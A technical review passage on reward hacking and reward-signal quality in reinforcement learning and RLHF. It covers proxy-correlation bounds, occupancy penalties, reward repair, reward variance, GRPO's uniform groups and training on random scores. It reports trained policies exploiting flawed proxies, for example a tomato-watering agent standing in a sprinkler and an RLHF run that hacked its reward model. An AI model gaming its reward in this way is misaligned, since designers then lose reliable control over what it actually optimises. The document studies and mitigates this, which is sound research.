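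The reverse is not true, as Laidlaw and colleagues show with a family of counterexamples. In one, with r = 0.5, the agent makes a single choice. Two thirds of the time it chooses between a good action and a bad one, with true rewards of 1 and −1 and proxy rewards of 1 and 0. The rest of the time its choice makes no difference, and it gets a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of −1. The base policy picks the good and bad actions with equal probability. Always taking the good action would raise the true value from 0 to 2/3 and the proxy value from 0 to 1/3, but the bound for this policy is about −0.6, and no policy has a positive bound. The proxy ranks the two actions correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is low because of a situation the agent can't influence.

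A weaker correlation lowers the limit on the guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the bound can never exceed √χ² · (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which shrinks as r falls. At a correlation of 0.45 and a divergence of 1.5, no proxy can guarantee a gain of more than about 0.29 standard deviations.

### Testing the penalty in five environments

Dropping the constants from the bound gives a training objective, the proxy value minus λ√χ², where λ = σ̃√(1 − r²). RLHF already uses a similar penalty, but it normally compares the two policies' action probabilities and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for changing both what is compared and how the difference is measured.

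They prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, which includes KL, can guarantee against a loss of true reward in every environment. Small changes in action can add up over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can end with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on changes in how often the policy visits each state detects this, because the patient spends time in states that were rare under the base policy. The χ² divergence also penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily than KL does. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, comparing state visits is equivalent to comparing action probabilities, so only the choice of divergence matters.

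The agent can't compute visit counts directly in large environments. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) instead trains a second neural network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and uses its output to estimate the ratio of their visit counts.

They tested it in five environments, with five random seeds per setting. In every environment the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it without a penalty reduced the true reward below the base policy's level. The table gives median true rewards, with traffic and glucose figures in thousands. The penalty column reports the best type and strength of penalty.

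| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | Favours cheap treatment over health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
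| RLHF | Uses a small, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | Rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In traffic, the best penalty recovered most of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while in the pandemic simulation the best penalty recovered about a fifth. The χ² penalty was best in four environments, and a KL penalty on visited states was best in the pandemic simulation. Penalties on action probabilities did little or nothing in the pandemic and glucose tasks but worked fairly well in traffic, where the best one reached −1.29.

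The RLHF test used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward and one with 70 million as the proxy. The researchers did not train on the larger model because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. The usual KL penalty reached a median of 16.81, close to the χ² penalty's 16.94, but was less reliable. When another language model compared the answers with the base policy's, the five χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs won between 12% and 54%, because one of them had hacked the proxy.

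These results depend on choosing the right penalty strength. In traffic, the best χ² penalty on visited state-action pairs used a coefficient of 0.00004. With a quarter of that coefficient, the median fell to −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. The researchers picked the best coefficient by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually can't do.

### When the correlation is unknown

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but train the agent against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They derive a formula for this worst case:

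G ≥ r·G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G̃²)

For All-0 and the trivial shaping reward, this gives −1.10 instead of −2.45, close to the actual loss of 1. But some algebra shows that the two bounds are positive for the same policies, those with G̃ greater than √((1 − r²) χ²). The sharper bound therefore doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies, including when the proxy is trivial.

Liu and colleagues ran both methods in the five environments, again with five seeds. ORPO improved on the base policy in four of them, but in the pandemic simulation its average true reward was −12.84, below the base policy's −12.01. The worst-case method improved on the base policy in all five, although ORPO earned more true reward in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF. The calculated worst cases were extremely pessimistic. In traffic, the worst-case method's policy beat the base policy by about 13 standard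 deviations under the actual true reward, but its calculated worst case was a loss of 268, and that of ORPO's policy was a loss of about 19,600.

Both methods need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it when the true reward is hidden. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in traffic, and the worst-case method beat the base policy only at 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.1, which should have been the most cautious choice, the average true reward was −1,428, compared with −1,004 for the base policy. The guarantee assumes an exact worst-case calculation, while the experiments rely on estimated visit ratios and imperfect training. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of state-action pairs with known true rewards. This would help with choosing the penalty, but a trivial reward can also correlate highly with the true reward on such a sample.

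*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead corrects the same traffic proxy. It collects preferences between runs of the policy trained on the current reward and runs of a reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction to add to the proxy. The training discourages corrections where the proxy already ranks a pair of runs correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising that of the better one, because designers' proxies often give bad behaviour too much reward.

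With simulated preferences, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering tasks. These policies also matched or beat those from every alternative tested, including learning a reward from preferences alone. The reference policy didn't have to be good, and a random one worked about as well. In the glucose task, however, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

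The paper also proves that, under strong assumptions, the repaired reward is unhackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues once the trained policy stops changing. One assumption is that people compare runs without error, by how far each falls short of optimal behaviour. Another is that the repaired reward agrees with every comparison. Under a trivial reward all runs would tie by this measure, so a single strict preference rules out a trivial reward, which the correlation test does not.

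The repair relies on the information in the original proxy. When the method started from a randomly initialised neural network instead, it did not reach near-optimal performance in the tomato-watering task. A random network is generally not trivial, but its ranking of policies has nothing to do with watering tomatoes. In such cases the paper recommends learning a reward from scratch.

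## A reward model that ranks every answer correctly but barely separates them

Two rewards that rank all policies identically can still train a language model to behave very differently. The definitions so far treat multiplying a reward by a positive number as harmless because it leaves the policy ordering unchanged. In practice, the size of the differences in reward also matters, because training weighs the reward against a penalty and stops after a limited number of steps. A reward that barely separates answers can therefore have almost the same effect as a trivial one.

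Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. The result is the base policy.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))), where r is the score. A gap of 1 in favour of y gives a probability of 73%. A gap of 0.01 gives 50.25%, hardly more than a coin toss.
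3. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a policy gradient method adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The third stage normally includes a penalty for moving away from the base policy. For each prompt, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ · KL(π, π_base)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_base(y)) over the answers that the policy π generates. It is zero when π and π_base are the same and positive otherwise. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

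### What a constant reward does

The reward and the penalty combine into an adjusted reward for each answer, r(y) − λ ln(π(y)/π_base(y)). The gradient of the objective is then

Σ π(y) · [adjusted reward of y − average adjusted reward] · ∇ ln π(y)

Suppose the reward model gives every answer the same score. Training starts at the base policy, where the logarithm is zero, so every bracket is zero and the expected gradient is zero too. (Methods that compare answers within a batch likewise learn nothing from a batch in which all scores are equal.)

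The objective is highest when all answers have the same adjusted reward, which gives

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a constant reward, the exponential factor is the same for every answer and cancels, so the optimum is the base policy. A constant reward on its own would let the model drift, but the penalty pulls it back. The same holds for a score that depends only on the prompt.

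### Equivalent rewards, different outcomes

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and λ is 0.1. The table shows the results of applying the formula for the optimum to three rewards, with the answers listed from worst to best. These figures, and those below for the same three answers, were calculated for this report.

| Rewards | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Reward variance under the base policy |
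|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any constant (base policy) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.00006 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

Multiplying the rewards 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 by 50 and subtracting 25 gives 0, 0.5 and 1. The two sets of rewards are therefore equivalent, with a STARC distance of 0 and a correlation of 1. Yet the original rewards leave the model close to the base policy, while the rescaled ones make it choose the best answer 99% of the time.

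At the optimum, a gap between two scores multiplies the odds of the better answer against the worse one by exp(gap/λ). With λ = 0.1, this factor is about 1.1 for a gap of 0.01 and 148 for a gap of 0.5. Reducing λ to 0.002 would give the closely spaced rewards the same optimum that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 have at λ = 0.1. But every gradient would be 50 times smaller, so training with the same small learning rate would take 50 times as long.

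### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues study this slowdown in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks pairs of answers, so they add a second measure, reward variance, which reflects how far apart the scores are. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the answers that a given policy generates for a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently generated answers.

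A language model gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the reward variance for a prompt is zero only if all answers to that prompt have the same score. It is therefore zero for every prompt exactly when the reward is trivial. Reward variance measures the degree of non-triviality, which depends on the current policy.

Before training, a designer can measure how much a reward model separates answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this by generating 16 answers to each prompt, computing the variance of their scores, and averaging the variances over prompts.

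The main theorem of Razin and colleagues gives a minimum training time. If t is the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by a chosen amount, then

t ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The variance is computed from the reward model's scores under the base policy and averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to increases in any reward, including the true reward. C depends on the chosen increase, λ, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller and C stays the same, the minimum time is ten times longer.

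The proof has four steps:

1. Split the answers into those with an adjusted reward within some distance c of the average, and outliers. By Chebyshev's inequality, the outliers have a total probability of at most the variance divided by c².
2. The answers near the average contribute at most a multiple of c to the gradient, because their brackets are small. The outliers contribute at most a multiple of the variance divided by c², because they are rare. Choosing c close to the cube root of the variance balances the two, so the gradient is at most a multiple of that cube root.
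3. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. However, the variance can grow no faster than a multiple of its own 4/3 power, which keeps it small for a time proportional to the variance to the power −1/3.
4. During that time the parameters hardly move. The probabilities of the answers therefore hardly change, and neither does the average of any reward.

For simplified policies with a separate adjustable number for each answer, the proofs use a stronger bound, in which the reward variance is raised to the power −1/2. In the three-answer example, the closely spaced rewards have 2,500 times less variance, so this bound is 50 times higher. That matches the slowdown when λ is reduced to 0.002.

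*MMR1* (2025) proves the complementary result that, for a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement in training reward from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Whether the true reward also improves depends on the reward model's accuracy.

### An inaccurate reward model can train faster

A second theorem by Razin and colleagues, again for the simplified policies, compares two extreme reward models. The first ranks all answers correctly but gives them scores between 0 and 1/T, where T can be arbitrarily large. The variance of these scores is at most 1/T², so the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to T.

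The second reward model gives a score of 1 to one good answer and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. If there are 1,000 answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet training quickly makes the good answer more likely, as long as the KL penalty is small and the base policy already generates that answer reasonably often. The true reward rises because the only large gap in scores is between the good answer and the rest.

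This doesn't mean accuracy is harmful. The full theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every accuracy level some reward models train the language model quickly and others slowly. The fast reward model in the example is also hackable, and it gives the language model no incentive to find an even better answer.

Low reward variance slows training even if the ranking contains no errors, so it is a separate problem from unreliable scores on unfamiliar answers. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also warns about those unreliable scores.

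### Informative for one policy, flat for another

The same reward model can have high reward variance under one base policy and low variance under another. Suppose it gives one good answer a reward of 1 and every other answer −1. If the base policy generates the good answer with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.0004 when p = 0.0001, because almost every answer the policy generates then gets the same reward of −1.

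Razin and colleagues use two such reward models, each favouring a different good answer, to prove that neither is better for all base policies. The base policies they compare have the same average true reward, so the difference does not come from one of them starting out better.

The variance also changes during training. In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, it falls from 0.15 under the base policy to about 0.003 at the optimum, because the model then gives the best answer almost every time. The fall is harmless if the model has settled on good answers, but it also happens when the model settles on a narrow range of mediocre ones. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that reward variance fell steadily as image-generating models lost diversity during training with a standard method.

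### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the open language model Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with ranked answers. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward in place of human judgements.

The experiment used five reward models trained on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. They differed in how many training prompts had answers from Pythia itself (on-policy) rather than from the dataset (off-policy). A sixth reward model ranked all answers exactly as ArmoRM does, but its scores had low variance. For comparison, one training run used ArmoRM's scores directly as the reward.

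| Reward used in training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

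The researchers first rescaled each reward to have a standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. Reward variance measures only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the figures in the table are roughly the share of each reward's total variation that comes from those differences. About three quarters of the variation in the true reward is between prompts, and the language model can't learn from that part.

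Over three runs per reward, the perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the true reward more slowly than the models with on-policy accuracies of 59% to 66%. Early in training, using a learned reward model even worked better than using ArmoRM's scores directly, although success was measured by ArmoRM.

The researchers built the low-variance model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts and leaving the other half unchanged. This affects what the result means, because the reward was almost trivial on half of the prompts and fully informative on the rest, rather than a little too weak at separating answers on every prompt. The researchers report similar trends with other proportions and factors.

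Reward variance correlated at 0.834 with the gain in true reward after one epoch, which here covers half of the prompts. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.940. On-policy accuracy alone correlated at −0.283, but the perfectly accurate model strongly influences that figure, and according to the paper, accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with progress.

The same paper reports repeating the experiment in four other settings with the smaller Pythia-1B. The table gives the correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

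| Setting | Variance alone | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B (main experiment) | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling of rewards | 0.279 | 0.808 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.286 |

The main experiment thus gives the most favourable result for variance alone. Each correlation is also based on only six reward models, so it must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. In the last setting, five of the six reward models had nearly the same variance, so variance could do little to predict differences between them. Variance correlated more strongly with the reward used in training, at 0.66 to 0.98 across the five settings. This fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the proxy can rise and accuracy determines how much of that rise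 carries over to the true reward.

The advantage of the less accurate reward models is also temporary. Training lasted six epochs, or three passes over the prompts. With enough training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the base policy. A developer who can train for a long time, or who wants to stay close to the base policy, therefore has more reason to prefer an accurate reward model.

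### Publicly available reward models

A second experiment by Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models. At about 1 billion parameters, the best reward model depended on the language model. GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave the largest gain in true reward for Pythia, RM-Tulu-V2-8B for a fine-tuned Llama model, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Llama's instruction-tuned version. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.176 against 0.173 for Pythia. At about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain for all three language models tested, so the evidence that different language models need different reward models is weaker there.

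High variance isn't enough either. The fourth reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for all six language models and produced the largest gain in its own score each time. But it was also the least accurate and never produced the largest gain in true reward.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, provide independent evidence that how well a reward model works depends on the language model it trains. They trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different family than the language model, or when its training prompts differed from those used in RLHF, even for some reward models with top benchmark scores. Low reward variance could explain part of this, but so could low accuracy on the language model's own answers,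 and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

### When ranking is enough

Correct ranking is enough if the developer uses the reward model only to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, as Razin and colleagues prove. In the three-answer example, choosing the best of four answers returns the best possible answer 59% of the time, whether the scores are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 or 0, 0.5 and 1. With a constant reward and random tie-breaking, the rate is 20%, no better than the base policy's.

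Experiments support the distinction. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks. The models' average benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with their performance on this test, a much closer link than for RLHF. The researchers conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good RLHF but does not guarantee it. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, part of their benchmark's score also depends on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gaps among the correct ones.

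### Widening the gaps

Multiplying all the scores by a large number would fix this if training used exact gradients, but in practice training estimates gradients from a few sampled answers. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is small, noise can dominate the estimate, and multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the gradient. In their preliminary tests, rescaling did not change the trends. They suggest generating more answers per prompt to reduce the noise, or training the reward model to leave wider gaps between scores.

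Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, rescales scores automatically. It generates a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 therefore produce the same rescaled values as scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the small gaps are reliable, GRPO recovers the information in them.

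When the gaps between scores are small relative to the noise, GRPO turns that noise into a strong training signal. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. In the three-answer example, the error makes up about 62% of the total variance for the closely spaced scores, but less than 0.1% for the widely spaced ones. GRPO divides each set of scores by its standard deviation, so both sets have the same influence on training.

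*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this by removing the division when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a learned reward. Its win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 68.1% on another. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where an automatic check gives exact scores of 0 or 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, and enlarging the differences leads the generator to exploit flaws in the reward model.

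In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) change the spacing of the scores instead. For each group of answers, they choose new scores with the largest variance possible without changing the average or range or reversing a ranking. They prove that the new scores take at most three distinct values, so the method turns many strict rankings into ties. In tests with Pythia and two public reward models, averaged over four runs, it raised the true reward faster than ordinary GRPO did. Because GRPO already cancels any change of scale, the improvement probably comes from the new spacing rather than from the higher variance itself.

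The ties can be a problem. If the three answers form one group and scores can range from 0 to 1, the method replaces 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 with 0.014, 1 and 1. The variance rises from 0.00006 to 0.24, but the middle answer now ties with the best. With λ = 0.1 and no further rescaling, the optimal policy almost never gives the worst answer, but it gives the middle answer 60% of the time and the best answer only 40%. In real training the groups vary, so two answers that tie in one group may get different scores in another.

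## Identical and random scores in the training of language models

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such a reward ranks policies, since a model that solves more problems gets a higher average score. But in many training steps the model learns nothing from it, because all the answers it samples for a problem get the same score. Some models also improved greatly on mathematics tests when researchers assigned scores by coin toss, even though this gives all policies the same expected score.

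### Groups in which every answer scores the same

Most of this work uses GRPO, which rescales scores within a group of answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as an alternative that needs fewer computing resources than methods that train a second network, called a critic, to estimate how well the model should score. An answer's rescaled score, called its advantage, is (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one answer out of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard convention of setting the advantage to zero in this case. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the group's rewards then contribute no gradient, so only a KL penalty, if the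 developer uses one, still affects the model for that prompt.

A uniform group doesn't mean that the reward is trivial. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G answers in a group get the same score is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. The table gives this chance for several success rates. (These figures are new calculations, as are the other worked examples in this section.)

| Success rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
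|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | under 0.001% |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

*LEEPS* (2026) calls a prompt "trivial" at a training step if all the responses in its group get the same score. This differs from a trivial reward, which ranks all policies equally, because it describes only one sample of responses. The same prompt may well produce a group with mixed scores at the next step.

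Groups in which every response gets the same score waste computation and make training noisier, but they do not necessarily push it in the wrong direction. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, its average update before clipping would be 1 − 1/G times the exact gradient of the success rate, where G is the group size, and would come entirely from groups with mixed scores.

### Filtering out uniform groups

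*DAPO* (2025) describes a system that trained the model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt. As the model improved, it answered more prompts correctly all 16 times, so fewer prompts contributed to each update. The system therefore uses dynamic sampling, which discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full.

They added this and four other changes to GRPO one after another, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

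| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper limit on probability changes | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points. But the researchers added it last, so the table doesn't show how much it would help on its own. Filling each batch required more answers, but training needed fewer steps, so the total time hardly changed.

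*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result with eight answers per prompt. Dynamic sampling raised the quantity that training maximises but not the model's accuracy, and it required substantially more computation. The paper suggests that the filter may remove the correct answers and leave only inferior ones to compare. That explanation fits a filter on individual answers better than DAPO's filter, which drops whole groups of answers.

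Another criticism, from *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), is that a fixed group size biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the filter discards that problem in 85% of cases when the group has 16 answers. Reinforce-Ada instead adapts the number of answers to the prompt.

Groups of answers with identical scores only partly explain why models learn little from hard problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts produced a mixed group of eight answers. Hard prompts on which the model improved slowly produced one an average of 2.14 times per training run, compared with 3.13 times for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. However, 22% of these hard prompts produced at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable prompt.

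### Finding a signal in uniform groups

Some methods try to learn from uniform groups instead of discarding them. All the answers in such a group have the same score, so these methods need a training signal other than the differences between those scores.

One source of training signal is the model's own history. *BV-Blend* (2026) uses baselines from earlier training as well as from the current group. Suppose a model used to solve a problem 60% of the time and now gets all eight answers right. Each answer scores 0.4 above the old average, so training can reinforce them all while still relying on the true reward.

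When every answer in a group is wrong, *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) trains the model on correct solutions from a stronger teacher model. These solutions provide information about the right answer that the scores lack, but the teacher must be able to solve the problem.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews such remedies and describes a third method, RL-ZVP, which derives advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. Uncertainty is not evidence that a particular answer is correct, so only the group's overall score connects this signal to the task. The review concludes that finding a principled signal for uniform groups without external computation is still an open problem.

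In 2026, researchers still commonly gave uniform groups no weight and tried to produce fewer of them. LEEPS and an earlier method, GRESO, are designed to predict which prompts will be uninformative before the model answers them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter and increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard problems.

### Scores assigned by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested scores that carry no information. They gave each answer a score of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, regardless of its content. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so the reward is trivial.

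But random scores still differ within a sample. All 16 answers in a group get the same score only 0.003% of the time, and GRPO turns the ones and zeros into advantages close to 1 and −1. Although the advantages for any given answer average zero, each update still pushes the model in some direction.

Because of this difference between expectation and sample, a designer testing for triviality should score each answer at least twice. The coin-toss scores have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for scores of 0 and 1, so measuring variance from one score per answer would make the reward look highly informative. A second set of scores for the same answers would reveal the problem, because it would be unrelated to the first.

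Shao and colleagues also tried other probabilities of a score of 1. At 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, 98% of groups are uniform, so a batch of 64 prompts averages about one mixed group. But the single answer that scores 1 in that group gets an advantage of 3.9, because dividing by the small standard deviation makes up for the rarity of the reward. At 0, every group is uniform, and the model learned nothing.

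### Which models improved

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, without a KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test. The table shows how much it gained from each of five rewards.

| What earned a score of 1 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
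| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the coin-toss reward is trivial, since the other flawed rewards do rank policies. Even the reward for wrong answers requires the model to produce a readable answer, which often follows mostly sound reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain, because *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier Interconnects article by a co-author, reported gains of 15.8 points for random scores and 24.6 for correct ones.

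Random scores helped other models less than they helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one. The Llama and OLMo2 models stayed about the same or got worse. Random scores raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but the gains from flawed rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model.

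The starting score was also unusually easy to raise. When Shao and colleagues put a passage of meaningless placeholder text before each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68.8% of MATH-500 without further training. The improvement was almost as large as the one from random scores, which suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems it was failing.

### Does clipping favour old habits?

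Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The method usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers. Once a token in a rewarded answer has become 20% more likely than it was at the start of the batch, further increases no longer count. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024, but one with a probability of 0.85 can never reach it, because 1.2 × 0.85 is more than 1. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely choices more than likely ones, and could push random updates towards what the model already tends to do.

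In the experiments, random scores consistently raised accuracy only when clipping was used. Runs without clipping varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance. Two of the three methods of disabling clipping also reduced the number of updates by a factor of eight, so the models in those runs had less opportunity to change.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite in the same model: accuracy often rose without clipping, and clipping could lower it. They found that clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping.

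The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiments because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. Under random scores, the unclipped part averages zero, while the correction may push the same way at every step and add up over hundreds of updates. But the gains without clipping show that clipping isn't necessary. Chen and colleagues also found that the model's answers became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, and that accuracy could improve in either case, so concentrating on likely answers can't be the whole explanation.

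### Behaviour that was already there

Pushing a model towards its existing habits helps only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training on random scores raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

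Other experiments by Shao and colleagues support a causal link. Without any training, making the model begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same instruction lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo2 models. One OLMo2 model already used code in 98% of its answers but did better when it reasoned in words, so strengthening its coding habit would lower its accuracy.

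However, the increase in code explains only part of the gain. If answers with and without code had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share of code from 65% to 95.6% would have increased overall accuracy from 49.4% to 59.5%, or about 10 points. That is less than half of the 21.4 points that Shao and colleagues report. Some of the rest may come from better formatting, since the grader could parse only 78.9% of the original answers, or from less repetition, which the researchers found was also easy to achieve through training.

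Chen and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that stronger models benefit because random scores do them less damage. They measure this damage as the advantage that a group's correct answers lose when random scores replace accurate ones. In a group of 16 answers, the expected damage is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are.

This explains why strong models are more stable, but not why they improve. Random scores give correct answers no advantage on average, so the expected damage is the advantage that accurate scores would have given them. The damage is small for a strong model because accurate scores would have added little. By the same formula, a weak model with only two correct answers also has an expected damage of 1.75.

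### Familiar test questions

The model may also have seen the test during its original training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Training with random scores might then help the model recall answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this idea on newly generated calculation problems. Correct scores improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, but random scores produced at most small and unstable gains.

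Chen and colleagues argue that memorised questions can't explain the effect, because a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model R1 also improved. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. But they note that both the original Llama model and R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation.

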